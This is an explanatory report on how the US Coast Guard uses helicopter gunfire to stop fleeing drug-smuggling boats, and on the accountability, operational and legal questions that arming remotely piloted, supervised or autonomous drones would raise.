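# Human control and accountability for armed drones in maritime law enforcement

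## How coast guards stop fleeing boats, and where drones stand today

Coast guards do police work at sea. Their crews board vessels to look for drugs, smuggled migrants or illegal catches, and a vessel that receives a lawful order to stop must obey. One that flees is called a non-compliant vessel. It can be very hard to stop because its route can't be blocked on the open ocean and a small boat with big engines can outrun almost any ship. For more than 25 years, the United States Coast Guard has dealt with such boats by shooting out their engines from a helicopter. It calls this airborne use of force, which means firing from an aircraft, as a police measure, to make a vessel stop.

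Since at least 2017, officers and lawyers have asked whether an unmanned aircraft could do the same job. Building one is probably easier than working out who is responsible for what it does. In a helicopter, it is fairly clear who did what. A senior officer clears the crew to fire in a message called a statement of no objection, and a federal statute specifies who may order the shot. Both arrangements would need to be reviewed if the aircraft had no crew aboard. Someone must still command it, and someone must answer for a bullet that hits a person instead of an engine, even if software made part of the decision.

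### Boats that cutters could not catch

For a time in the 1990s, smugglers moved cocaine through the Caribbean in slow coastal freighters and fishing boats. Cutters, the Coast Guard's larger patrol vessels, could catch these, and the smugglers lost cargoes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. So they switched to the "go-fast", which Canty (2000) describes in *Developing Use of Force Doctrine* as a speedboat with powerful engines, a skeleton crew and spare barrels of fuel, able to carry up to a ton of cocaine across the Caribbean in one quick run. This is an insider's account, since Canty was legal adviser to the Coast Guard's law enforcement office while the service worked out its response. Admiral James Loy, then head of the Coast Guard, spoke of 60-knot boats (about 110 kilometers an hour) that outran his crews.

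Officials estimated that smugglers completed about 400 go-fast runs between July 1998 and July 1999. US vessels pursued 50 to 60 of them and boarded 16, or around 4 percent. A study that federal agencies sponsored in 1989 estimated that stopping 40 percent of smuggling vessels would deter 80 percent of would-be smugglers. Follow-up work to confirm this relationship had stalled for lack of money, so the 40 percent figure is somewhat doubtful, but the boarding rate was so far below it that the doubt hardly matters.

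Coast Guard crews often found the boats but could not stop them. In many cases a helicopter was overhead or within flying range while no ship could get close. Policy allowed helicopter crews to shoot only in self-defense, so they reported what they saw and flew home. Smugglers also benefited from national borders. According to Canty, a boat could pass through the waters of fourteen jurisdictions between Colombia and the US Virgin Islands, and foreign police need permission to follow it into each one.

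By the spring of 1998 the Coast Guard had concluded that it could stop go-fasts only from the air. The idea was controversial inside the service, especially among its aviators, who worried about safety. During 1998 Colombia and Panama used warning shots from helicopters to stop more than a dozen suspected go-fasts without mishap, which helped the case for the idea. Coast Guard crews then ran trials against still and moving targets, drawing on the experience of military aircrews.

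The result was a secretive project called Operation New Frontier. A 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute says the project combined a cutter with a flight deck, a fast pursuit boat that could work beyond the cutter's horizon, and an armed helicopter. The helicopter crew ordered the go-fast boat to stop. If it didn't, they fired warning shots from a door-mounted machine gun and, as a last step, fired precise shots into its engines. Once the boat was disabled, the slower vessels could catch up.

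Sources disagree about when this began, but the earlier date is more likely to be correct. The Naval Institute's article dates the first trial patrol to 2000, when two cutters stopped all six go-fasts they detected. Canty, citing newspaper reports from September 1999, writes that helicopter crews used this method to seize over 2,000 pounds of cocaine in the fiscal year that ended that month.

### HITRON and its record

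The Coast Guard soon made the arrangement permanent by creating a dedicated unit, the Helicopter Interdiction Tactical Squadron (HITRON), in Jacksonville, Florida. The squadron made its 1,000th drug interdiction in August 2025, when a crew disabled a smuggling boat in the eastern Pacific, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Force Design 2028 Initial Update* (2026), a progress report on the service's reorganization. The same report values the drugs that HITRON intercepted in fiscal 2025 at over $3.3 billion. *HITRON unveils Blackfin Paint Scheme to Mark Record Interdictions* (Villa Rodriguez, 2026) connects the squadron with more than 511,000 pounds of seized cocaine, but that is roughly what the entire Coast Guard seized in its record year, and much of it came from boats that stopped when ordered to.

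In one such case in May 2026, the cutter *Tahoma* met three suspected drug boats at once, about 90 miles off Cartagena, Colombia, and sent two small boats and a helicopter after them. Two stopped on command, and the third fled. CBS News' *Coast Guard intercepts "triple threat" of boats holding 3 tons of cocaine* (2026) describes video of an airman firing into the water ahead of the fleeing boat, the aircrew shooting at its engines, and the people aboard jumping into the sea. The aircrew that had fired on the boat was also the first in a position to help, and threw them rescue floats. The Coast Guard reported no injuries and just over 6,000 pounds of cocaine from the three boats.

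HITRON has not closed the gap that worried planners in the 1990s. According to the Naval Institute's 2017 article, the Coast Guard stopped fewer than one in five known narcotics shipments bound for the United States because too few ships could carry an armed helicopter, a shortage that worsened when the Navy retired a class of frigates in 2015. That shortage is the main practical argument for armed drones.

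The crewed squadron is not about to disappear, though. Newsroom America's *DHS Secretary Mullin Tours Coast Guard's Elite HITRON Squadron in Jacksonville* (2026) reports that its crews showed the Secretary of Homeland Security a live-fire exercise at sea in October 2026. The Coast Guard as a whole is also buying 25 new crewed helicopters for $1.8 billion, with production deliveries starting in 2030, according to Defense Daily's *Sikorsky Nabs $1.8 Billion To Build Coast Guard's New MH-60R/CG Helicopters*.

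### The levels of force

Coast Guard policy rests on the minimum force necessary. Its crews learn to think of force as a scale and to climb it only as far as the situation demands. Canty sets out the scale as it stood when the helicopter program began:

- The lowest level is the mere presence of officers, followed by spoken orders.
- Next come tools that are unlikely to do lasting harm, such as nets that foul a boat's propellers and small rubber "sting balls" first made for riot control.
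- A warning shot is a shot ahead of the vessel, as a signal to stop.
- Disabling fire goes into the vessel's engines or steering, and not at people, with the aim of stopping the boat at the least risk to those aboard.

The Coast Guard classes the warning shot as a signal and not as a use of force, even though it sits near the top of this scale, one step below disabling fire. The people in the boat may still see a machine gun firing in front of them as force.

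Coast Guard officers may use deadly force, meaning force likely to cause death or serious injury, only when someone's life or safety is threatened, not merely because a boat refuses to stop. Disabling fire differs from deadly force in its aim and likely result, though the same rifle could be used for either. When Canty wrote, policy prohibited both warning shots and disabling fire where there was a significant possibility of injuring a person.

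Disabling fire has to be accurate because an outboard engine on a bouncing speedboat is a small target, and the person steering may be standing right beside it. A stray shot could injure or kill that person, even if the gunner meant only to stop the boat. The Coast Guard armed its helicopters only after trials persuaded it that trained crews could hit engines reliably. Anyone who proposes to arm a drone has to show that it can hit engines just as reliably.

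### Remotely piloted, supervised, autonomous

People use the word "drone" for machines that work in very different ways, and who can be responsible for a shot depends on those differences. Three terms describe most of these differences.

A remotely piloted aircraft has a human pilot in another location. The pilot or a colleague flies it, aims and fires its weapons, and makes each decision. A supervised system selects its own actions while a person watches and can approve or stop them. An autonomous system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and fires on them without further human action.

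A person supervising a machine can be "in the loop", meaning the machine cannot fire until the person approves, or "on the loop", meaning it will fire unless the person stops it. Suppose a drone's software has picked out a go-fast's engine and is holding its aim when the operator looks away for ten seconds. If the operator is in the loop, this only delays the shot, but an operator on the loop may miss the chance to stop it.

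The terms describe particular functions, so a single aircraft can be autonomous in one and entirely dependent on people in another. For example, a U.S. Coast Guard notice about the 2024 contract for the drones that now fly from its cutters lists "fully automated flight operations" among the requirements, but the payload consists of cameras and communications relays, with no weapons.

Product names are also an unreliable guide to autonomy. In 2009 the US Army tested a weapon called the Autonomous Rotorcraft Sniper System, which could fire up to ten accurate shots a minute from a hovering helicopter and hit a small moving target 1,000 meters away. Its computer recalculated the ballistics several times a second to allow for weather, and its mount canceled out much of the aircraft's motion. According to the Naval Institute's article, the controls included a modified Xbox game controller, which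 suggests that a person still aimed the weapon. By the definitions above, that would make it closer to a remotely piloted gun with very good stabilization than to an autonomous weapon.

### What the Coast Guard flies in December 2026

The U.S. Coast Guard sorts its drones by range. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* page lists over 330 short-range systems in the field and more than 600 trained remote pilots. The short-range drones are small craft, made by Parrot and Skydio, that carry cameras for inspections, searches and police work. The Coast Guard bought 125 more of the Skydio model for $4.3 million in its first round of spending from a robotics fund of nearly $350 million.

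Medium-range drones matter more here because they already take part in stopping boats. Since 2018, Insitu has supplied drones to the Coast Guard's largest patrol ships, the national security cutters. In June 2024, the Coast Guard chose a successor, Shield AI's V-BAT, which takes off and lands vertically. The contract is worth up to $198.1 million and calls for at least 12 hours of flight a day. Under both contracts, the company owns and operates the drones, so the person at the controls works for a contractor. Coast Guard crews finished testing the V-BAT aboard two cutters in July 2025, and the drone began flying from land in January 2026 to watch the southwestern border and its sea approaches, as reported in Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Expanding Use Of V-BAT UAS To Land Operations*.

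In August 2025, a V-BAT drone from the cutter *Stone* tracked a smuggling boat south of the Galápagos Islands. Its manufacturer, Shield AI, said the drone kept continuous watch and guided in the helicopter whose crew disabled the boat's engine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard highlights push for drones to aid operations* (2025). In a January 2026 update, the Coast Guard likewise credited the V-BAT with surveillance, tracking and targeting from its cutters. A drone can already supply much of the information that leads to disabling fire, but people in a helicopter still decide whether to shoot and fire the shot.

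The Coast Guard has until now shared long-range drones with US Customs and Border Protection, the border agency in the same department. Joint crews in Texas fly the MQ-9A Guardian, a relative of the military's Reaper, and logged over 11,000 flight hours with it in fiscal 2024. On September 25, 2026, the Coast Guard ordered four of the newer MQ-9B for itself from General Atomics. The order cost $247.8 million, including ground stations and equipment, according to Seapower's *Coast Guard acquires four MQ-9B long-range UAVs* (2026). The drones are attractive for their endurance, since an MQ-9 can gather intelligence for about 24 hours, while a patrol by one of the Coast Guard's C-130 airplanes lasts about 14, according to Army Times' *Coast Guard to get first MQ-9 drones* (2025).

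Two new Coast Guard offices manage its robotic and autonomous systems. The Robotics and Autonomous Systems Program Executive Office, set up in July 2025, buys and maintains the machines. In 2026 the service added the Office of Robotics and Autonomous Forces, known as CG-781, which handles training, standards and tactics and runs a new career specialty for robot operators, ExecutiveGov reported. If the Coast Guard ever developed tactics for an armed drone, CG-781 would presumably be involved.

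### Nobody has armed one yet

No coast guard appears to have armed a drone for police work as of December 2026, though this judgment rests on a public record that is thin for many of them. A US Coast Guard spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the four MQ-9Bs are not expected to carry weapons, according to The Vanguard USA's *Coast Guard orders its first four MQ-9B drones for $247.8M*. Japan's coast guard has flown a version of the same aircraft since 2022, and General Atomics' *Japan Buys Two SeaGuardians from GA-ASI* (2024) lists its jobs as surveillance, search and rescue, and disaster response. The nearest precedent is on land. In 2015 North Dakota became the first US state to let its police arm drones, though only with less-than-lethal weapons.

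The Naval Institute's 2017 article is still a useful statement of the case for arming drones to stop boats. It proposed starting with an unmanned helicopter, the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, because it could hover beside a boat and work up from lights and loudspeakers to disabling fire, as HITRON's crews already do. The Fire Scout would put no aircrew at risk and could stay up nearly three times as long as the crewed helicopter. Smaller armed drones might later fly from the 58 planned fast response cutters, which have no flight deck. That could more than double the number of ships able to stop a go-fast from the air.

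The article also considered objections. Many people associate armed drones with assassination, and the Coast Guard depends on public trust. It also relies on some 45 agreements and arrangements with other countries for access to their waters and ships, and those governments might object. China could treat American use of armed drones as permission to do the same. A smuggler who would hesitate to shoot at a crewed helicopter might be willing to shoot at a drone. These objections still apply, and the first has become stronger since September 2025, when the US military began its lethal strikes on suspected smuggling boats.

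Those strikes prompted the one explicit legal barrier to arming the Coast Guard's drones. Early in 2026, House and Senate negotiators worried that the Department of Homeland Security might put missiles on the service's new aircraft, although congressional aides said the Coast Guard had shared no such plan. The negotiators added a ban, but their first draft was so broad that it would also have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed drones, and the House corrected it, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026). The final text, section 219 of the department's funding act for fiscal 2026, provides $98 million for MQ-9 aircraft and forbids using the department's money to buy long-range drones "with kinetic capabilities" or to add such capabilities to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026)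 confirms that the provision became law.

The ban applies only to money from that act and earlier ones, so a later funding act could drop it without a repeal. The U.S. Congress also left "kinetic capabilities" undefined in the section. The phrase surely includes missiles and, on an ordinary reading, the guns needed for disabling fire. But the ban covers only long-range aircraft, not a medium-range drone launched from a cutter, which is much closer to the kind discussed in the 2017 article.

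## Who decides at each step from sighting to disabling fire

An armed drone that replaced a helicopter crew would have to take over the whole pursuit, and shooting is a small part of that. Before the first shot, people have to find a boat, decide that it is suspicious, work out which country it belongs to and order it to stop. Once they start shooting, they have to recognize when to stop. Some of these decisions are already easy to automate, but those that depend on reading how people in a small boat are behaving are much harder.

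### One pursuit from start to finish

The Coast Guard's investigation of a fatal case shows the steps in unusual detail. On August 30, 2016, an aircraft on routine patrol over the eastern Pacific spotted a boat with outboard engines, tarps, rectangular packages and extra fuel, according to *Coast Guard Releases Report on Death of Suspected Drug Smuggler* (2017), a Guns.com summary of the investigation. The cutter *Mohawk* went to intercept it with an armed helicopter and reached it just before sunset.

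Suspecting a boat is a separate decision from finding it. In December 2016, a different patrol aircraft spotted a 30-foot boat in the same ocean, and a court opinion on FindLaw lists the observer's reasons for suspecting it. The boat showed no sign of nationality and was moving unusually fast along a known smuggling route. It was a type commonly used for fishing, but it had two outboard engines, a lot of fuel and a large tarp over its cargo. A fisherman could have an innocent reason for any one of these, so the observer had to judge them together.

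The observer reports the boat, and someone else decides whether to chase it. Aboard the cutter *Stone* in February 2025, the captain made that decision. *Four boats in 15 minutes* (Murray, 2026) describes how an officer watching video from the ship's drone noticed a white line in the water and asked the drone's operator to look again. The line was the wake of a go-fast boat. The captain called in the helicopter and boat crews, weighed the risks and told them he would count stopping even one boat as a win.

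The next question is the boat's nationality, because on the high seas a country may normally police only vessels on its own register. The *Mohawk*'s helicopter crew saw no markings on the boat. That is typical of go-fasts, as Canty explains, and allows the Coast Guard to board and look for papers in case the boat has no nationality. If the master claims a country's nationality, officials ask that country's government to confirm it. An aircrew can look for a flag or a home port on the stern, but it can't settle such a claim. The Eleventh Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, reviewed a 2019 case in which American officers at sea sent the results of their questioning to the Coast Guard district in Miami, which coordinates operations in the Caribbean.

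The *Mohawk*'s helicopter crew turned on blue lights and broadcast warnings in English and Spanish. Someone then has to decide whether the people in the boat have understood the order and are refusing it. They usually don't reply, so the best evidence is what they do. In a case the Miami Herald reported, federal agents in a patrol boat switched on lights and sirens, and the operator of the suspect boat turned around to look at them and kept going. The agents then fired two warning shots, followed by eight rounds into the engines. The people in the go-fast that the *Mohawk* was pursuing were throwing packages into the sea, which suggests that they knew who was following them.

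The helicopter crew already had permission from their superiors for warning shots and disabling fire. The crew fired three machine-gun volleys ahead of the boat, using tracer rounds, which glow in flight. Fifteen minutes after the first packages went overboard, and now in the dark, the *Mohawk*'s marksman fired 10 rounds from a .50-caliber rifle at the engines, and the boat stopped. The U.S. Congress has given the decision to fire to the individual "in command or in charge" of the aircraft, who can also skip the warning shot in some circumstances. The marksman fires "on command" (Weydert, 2026, *Behind the scenes with HITRON*).

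The marksman, who has the best view of the engines, largely decides when to cease fire. Aboard the *Stone*'s helicopter, one pilot flew while the other coordinated the operation and tracked the other boats. The marksman told Murray that he had to keep shooting until every engine was dead, since a boat with one good engine could still get away. He fired 33 or 36 rounds to stop three boats with two engines each. A fourth boat stopped when the helicopter approached, so he did not fire on it.

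Even a helicopter crew that close does not always know what its shots have done. When the *Mohawk*'s boarding team reached the go-fast, it found a 35-year-old Ecuadorian with a fatal abdominal wound. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard releases investigation report on death of suspected smuggler* (2017) says that fragments from one of the 10 rounds killed him, without a direct hit, and that investigators concluded the aircrew had followed the law and Coast Guard policy. In January 2024 another man died after disabling fire near the Dominican Republic, and there too the boarding team identified the injury, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Such deaths are very rare for a squadron with 1,000 interdictions, as The Maritime Executive's *HITRON Catches its 1,000th Smuggling Boat, Using Force Without Fatalities* (2025) points out, although its headline says there were none.

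### Where the human decision goes

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), a study that Congress requested, divides an operation into gathering data, analyzing it, deciding and acting, and argues that software can help with all four. It separates "autonomy in motion" (vehicles that control themselves) from "autonomy at rest" (software that analyzes data and gives advice). So even when a person flies a drone by hand, software might choose which boats that person looks at.

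Detection and tracking are the easiest steps to automate. The *Stone*'s drone was a ScanEagle, a model that can carry a visual search system and survey up to 1,000 square miles of sea per flight hour, according to the National Academies. Nobody can study that much water closely on a screen. Weydert reports that drones already follow smugglers for hours before a helicopter moves in. Aiming can also be automated, as the Army's 2009 sniper system demonstrated. The steps between finding a boat and aiming at it are harder to automate because they depend on what people have understood and what they are about to do.

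With a remotely piloted drone, people would make the same decisions in the same order, but probably from several places. A helicopter's two pilots and marksman sit within a few feet of each other. *Fog of War*, a post on the website MetaFilter, quotes a press report about a Predator drone missile strike that killed US Marines in Afghanistan by mistake. That mission involved people at four locations, and such teams share video and communicate by voice and text message. A police drone would not need as large a team, but a pilot ashore, a gunner at the next console and a commander on a cutter would already have one more link to manage than a helicopter crew does.

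With a supervised drone, a person would make many of these decisions only by approving or stopping what software proposed. With an autonomous drone, whoever activated it would choose the area, the hours, the features that make a boat suspicious and the conditions for firing before the flight, without having seen the boat or anyone in it. The table compares these arrangements with today's practice, and its three drone columns are hypothetical.

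| Step | What it mainly takes | Helicopter today | Remotely piloted drone | Supervised drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Image analysis (open to automation) | Patrol aircrews and drone operators | Operator, with alerts from software | Software, while a person watches | Software |
| Classification as a suspect | Image analysis and judgment about people | Observer reports, cutter's captain decides | The same people, from video | Software proposes, a person confirms | Software, by criteria people chose before launch |
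| Nationality | Judgment, and answers from other governments | Aircrew looks for markings, officials ashore settle claims | Operator looks for markings, officials ashore settle claims | Software looks for markings, officials ashore settle claims | Software looks for markings, and must wait for people if anyone makes a claim |
| Order to stop | Judgment about whether people understood | Pilots | Operator, by light and loudspeaker | Software gives the order, a person judges the response | Software does both |
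| Warning shots | Judgment about people nearby | On-scene commander orders, gunner fires | Remote commander orders, operator fires | Software proposes, a person approves or can stop it | Software |
| Decision to use disabling fire | Judgment about people near the engines | On-scene commander | Remote commander | Software proposes, a person approves or can stop it | Software |
| Aiming | Ballistics (open to automation) | Marksman | Operator, with a stabilized gun | Software | Software |
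| Ceasing fire | Judgment about injury, surrender and people in the water | Marksman or either pilot | Operator, from delayed video | Software, or a person who notices in time | Software |
| Boarding or rescue | Judgment about people | Boarding team, with help from the aircrew | Boarding team | Boarding team | Boarding team, after the drone alerts it |

A fully autonomous drone would have trouble establishing a boat's nationality. Its software might read a flag or a name on the hull, but if someone aboard radios that the boat is Ecuadorian, only Ecuador's government can confirm that. The drone would have to wait for people to answer or ignore the claim.

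### Seeing, warning and shooting from a distance

A person who controls a drone from far away sees a delayed picture. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel through a geostationary satellite, so receiving the picture and sending a command back take about half a second in total, not counting computer processing. A 60-knot boat covers about 15 meters in that time. Software can correct for steady motion by predicting where the boat's engine will be, but it is much harder to predict that someone will step in front of the engine.

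A direct radio link avoids the satellite but needs a clear line of sight. UNOLS, an American association of research-ship operators, has published a ScanEagle procedure for trials aboard the cutter *Bertholf*, and it lists a line-of-sight antenna as part of the system. The need for line of sight is a particular problem for shooting, because the aircraft has to fly low. The *Mohawk*'s helicopter descended to about 150 feet, some 300 yards behind the go-fast. From that height the radio horizon is roughly 15 nautical miles away, and the height of the ship's antenna adds to that range. A drone that had found a boat 60 miles out could therefore lose its link as it descended to fire, unless a satellite or a second aircraft relayed the signal.

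The effect of a lost link depends on the drone's design. A remotely piloted drone, or a supervised drone with a person in the loop, can't fire without a command, so the boat would probably escape. If the person is on the loop, losing the link removes the only means of stopping the gun, so the drone would need a rule that makes it cease fire whenever the link fails. An autonomous drone would continue without the link. Someone could also attack the link or the drone's software. The National Academies suggest fitting a drone with sensors from different suppliers, so that it can check one against another if an attacker corrupts its navigation data.

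Another difficulty is that a camera zoomed in far enough to show a person's hands shows little else. The *Stone*'s crew thought they had found one boat until the drone panned and three more appeared. The go-fasts scattered soon after the helicopter arrived, and before shooting, its crew had to make sure no other boat was in the line of fire. While the marksman dealt with one boat, the coordinating pilot was looking almost 180 degrees the other way at the next. To watch both at once, a drone would need at least two cameras and two people, or very good software. It would also need someone to handle the radio, which one pilot remembered as chaos because everybody wanted information from the aircraft.

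People in a boat may not even notice a drone's order to stop. An orange helicopter with flashing lights is hard to mistake for anything else, but the V-BAT that the Coast Guard tested had a nine-foot wingspan. At night, over the noise of outboard engines, the people in the boat might not know it was there, let alone that it was the police. Being hard to notice is useful for surveillance, but a drone that gives orders has to be conspicuous, and its operator has to be able to tell that the people below have noticed it.

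Technology can help most with hitting the engine. Investigators had another marksman test the rifle from the *Mohawk* case, and it could put two out of three shots into a 2-inch circle at 100 yards. At 300 yards that becomes a 6-inch circle, without accounting for the movement of the helicopter and the boat. Two of the 10 rounds in that case missed the boat. The Army's remote sniper system, by comparison, could hit a small moving target from more than three times that distance. The U.S. Naval Institute's 2017 article reports that its developers built the prototype mostly from off-the-shelf parts, and that the gun later hit targets from both a Vigilante helicopter drone and a crewed Huey.

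That system also calculated the probability of a hit several times a second. This would be useful to an operator, but it is only the probability of hitting the engine, and fragments can kill someone who is nowhere near the point of aim. A better gun would cause fewer stray shots, but to prevent a death like the one in 2016, the shooter would also have to know where everyone in the boat was and how a bullet breaks up when it strikes metal.

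### When smugglers cover their engines

Smugglers have noticed that Coast Guard crews try hard not to hurt them. A New York Times video, whose transcript Radio Mega reposted, shows HITRON crews practicing against boats whose occupants shield the engines with their bodies. Other smugglers jump into the sea because they know the crew will then stop police work and begin a rescue. HITRON's commander puts its success rate at 97 percent once a helicopter is above a boat, so these tactics seldom succeed for long. They are still a good test of any replacement for the crew, because somebody has to notice what the smugglers are doing and hold fire, perhaps within a second.

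In a helicopter, the marksman watches the engine through a sight and can choose not to fire. If someone falls overboard, a pilot may see it first and can tell the marksman to stop. The crew can then wait, change position or stay with anyone in the water.

The gunner of a remotely piloted drone would also see a person lying across an engine, though after a slight delay. A person who jumps overboard is a greater worry, because a boat at 60 knots moves about 30 meters away from a swimmer every second and a camera following the engine soon loses sight of them. Unless someone else is watching a wider view, the operator may keep shooting at the boat while a person drowns behind it. Any rescue then depends on how far away the cutter is. People can be lost even when officers are close by. In a 2024 pursuit by a Dutch boat with Coast Guard officers aboard, a go-fast caught fire and sank after the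 officers fired in self-defense, and the U.S. Coast Guard reported that three people who went overboard were not recovered.

Supervised systems might be better at detecting people, because software that recognizes human shapes can watch every camera at once and does not get tired. It could spot a swimmer whom the operator missed. But an operator on the loop would still have very little time to stop the gun. At the Army system's top rate of ten shots a minute, the operator has six seconds between shots to see the person, understand what is happening and send a stop command over a delayed link.

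For an autonomous drone, someone would have to decide in advance when it may fire at an engine with people nearby. The rule could forbid firing when anyone is within a set distance of the engine. Because the person steering a go-fast boat may stand right beside the engine, a strict limit would prevent nearly every shot, and smugglers would quickly learn to stop the drone from firing by keeping someone there. A looser limit would require someone to decide how much risk to impose on the people aboard before anyone had seen the boat. A marksman faces the same tradeoff, but can watch for a few seconds to see whether a man is settling in to cover the engine or has just lost his footing.

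### The 2017 proposal and later trials

The Naval Institute's article proposes a drone that copies the helicopter as closely as possible, which would avoid many of these problems. The first test aircraft would have to take off from and land on a cutter, exchange data with it and keep up with a go-fast. The article recommends the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, which would need a search radar, day and night cameras, a blue light, a spotlight, a long-range loudspeaker and a gun. The smaller version of the aircraft can operate up to 110 nautical miles away. The loudspeaker and lights provide a way to give the order, but the article says little about how to judge the response and does not explain who would give the command to fire.

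The article based its case partly on public opinion, arguing that people would accept an armed drone more easily in this role than in a new or secret one because airborne use of force already had a long record and a good reputation. It cited a 2016 Connecticut bill that would have banned weapons on drones but exempted the police. Supporters of the exemption said it would help protect officers and the public in cases such as a mass shooting, while opponents feared militarized policing and a slippery slope. The bill died in committee, which is weak evidence of what the public would tolerate at sea.

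The article also predicted that smugglers would adapt. If armed drones caught more go-fasts, traffickers might switch to semisubmersibles, which ride so low in the water that they are hard to see, or fly their own drones to watch for patrols. Hostile governments could present the program as an extension of drone warfare. The article recommended wargaming these reactions before the Coast Guard committed to the program. Two years later, Sinclair (2019), in *A Few Armed (Drones), Judiciously Stationed*, described the Coast Guard's use of armed drones as inevitable and asked whether existing law was sufficient for it.

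The closest recent trial, the Navy's annual Fleet Experimentation exercise (FLEX), took place off Key West, Florida, from April 24 to 30, 2026, and used unmanned boats as well as aircraft. Long-endurance drones found and designated a target and passed the data to fast unmanned boats, which closed the distance, according to DroneXL (2026). Crewed helicopters and the warship *Wichita* also took part. Seapower reported that together they found, tracked and targeted a captured drug boat, in a scenario that ended with a law enforcement interdiction. The Navy went further in its photo captions, writing that the system "engaged" captured drug boats, which could mean anything from blocking a boat's path to firing on it. The exercise is good evidence that machines can share the work of finding and chasing a boat. It is much weaker evidence about disabling fire, partly because a captured boat has no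 smugglers aboard who might lie across the engines.

People still controlled the unmanned boats, but they were not necessarily sailors. *Flex 2026 in Key West, Florida* (DVIDS, 2026), a captioned photograph from the military's image service, shows contractors at the controls of one boat. Another DVIDS photograph, taken three days later, shows civilian government workers monitoring and operating several. If such a boat or drone carried a gun for disabling fire, the person best placed to see a smuggler step in front of the engine might be a contractor.

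## Legal limits on firing, and whether a machine can apply them

When a smuggler steps in front of an engine, whoever controls the gun has perhaps a second to apply several bodies of law. American constitutional law limits what police may do to someone who flees. The law of the sea determines whether the Coast Guard may stop the boat, and international tribunals and human rights bodies have limited how it may do so. Lawyers wrote nearly all of these rules with a human officer in mind, and the rules they have written for autonomous weapons mostly concern war.

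### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and stopping a person counts as a seizure. Canty derives the limits on Coast Guard fire from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis police officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was running from a burglary. The Court held that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court held that all force used in an arrest or stop must be reasonable. Judges assess this from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, considering how serious the crime is, whether the suspect is an immediate threat and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing.

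A typical go-fast boat crew is committing a serious crime and fleeing, but threatens nobody. The crime and flight may justify disabling fire, but not deadly force. Congress has authorized the Coast Guard to fire into a vessel that ignores a warning, but the seizure must still be reasonable under the Constitution.

Removing the aircrew makes deadly force harder to justify. A helicopter crew may shoot back at a smuggler who fires on them because they are in danger. When a smuggler fires on a drone, only equipment is at risk, so its operator would usually have no grounds for deadly force unless the smuggler also threatened a boarding team or someone else nearby.

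It is also unclear who the "reasonable officer on the scene" would be. For a remotely piloted drone, a court would probably consider what a reasonable operator could have known from the video. That creates an incentive to use poor cameras, because an operator who sees less could have known less. A sensible court would then examine the decision to fire with such a poor view. The Supreme Court made that easier in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), when it unanimously rejected a rule that confined judges to the last moments before a shot. Judges must consider all the relevant events that led up to the shot. If an operator joined a pursuit only to approve the software's proposed shot, a court would still weigh the previous twenty minutes, even though the operator might know very little about them.

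The Fourth Amendment would probably still apply if an autonomous drone fired the shot. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had allegedly parked an unlit truck across a highway behind a bend, and a fleeing driver died when he hit it. The Supreme Court treated this as a seizure because the police had meant the truck to stop him. By the same reasoning, if an autonomous drone disabled a boat, the officials who launched the drone would have carried out a seizure, even if none of them chose when to fire.

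Courts have seldom objected to warning shots or disabling fire at sea. In *United States v. Streifel* (1981), a federal appeals court found warning shots reasonable as the least drastic way to stop the ship *Roondiep*. In *United States v. Del Prado-Montero* (1984), another court upheld the seizure of the *Ranger*, which had stopped only after both warning shots and disabling fire. These rulings help the Coast Guard, but they are fairly weak authority for an armed drone. Both came from criminal prosecutions rather than lawsuits by people injured by gunfire, and both predate the helicopter program. No court appears to have considered disabling fire from an unmanned aircraft.

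On land, American police work under stricter rules. The Department of Justice forbids its officers to fire warning shots outside prisons. Canty attributes the difference to the surroundings, since a bullet fired at a car in a crowded street may well hit a bystander, while the open sea is usually empty. This argument is sound for people outside the boat but does not apply to those inside, who are often closer to the target than anyone on a sidewalk would be.

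### Whether foreigners have this protection

Most people in go-fasts are foreigners outside US waters, and the Fourth Amendment may not protect them. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The majority also found no sign that the framers had meant it to restrain American actions against foreigners in international waters. That remark was not necessary to decide the case, but lower courts have relied on it in cases about boats.

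Canty wrote in 2000 that the question was arguable but had mattered little in practice. Coast Guard crews rarely know whether an American is aboard, so the service follows constitutional standards everywhere as a matter of policy. A drone operator would have the same reason for caution, because a camera can't show anyone's citizenship.

But policy is a weaker protection than a constitutional right, because the executive branch can change a policy without Congress and a foreigner may have no way to enforce it. The *Garner* rule may therefore protect an Ecuadorian on an unregistered boat only to the extent that the Coast Guard chooses to follow it.

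### Permission to stop the boat

A shot can satisfy every test of reasonableness and still be unlawful if the Coast Guard had no right to stop the boat. On the high seas, only a vessel's flag state, the country that registered it, has authority over it. The main exception is the right of visit, in Article 110 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not ratified the convention but treats most of it as customary law.

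The right of visit allows a government ship or aircraft to check a vessel's nationality if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading, unauthorized broadcasting or a lack of nationality. It also covers a vessel that seems to share the visiting ship's nationality but shows a foreign flag or none. Drug smuggling is not one of these grounds, so the Coast Guard usually relies on a go-fast's lack of markings to suspect that it has no nationality. The United States holds that any country may enforce its law aboard a boat with no nationality, though some legal scholars think the country needs a further connection to the boat. If another government confirms that the boat is on its register, the Coast Guard needs that government's consent to take further action.

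An unmanned aircraft can probably help exercise this right, since the convention covers aircraft clearly marked and identifiable as being on government service. But a person still has to board the ship and read its papers.

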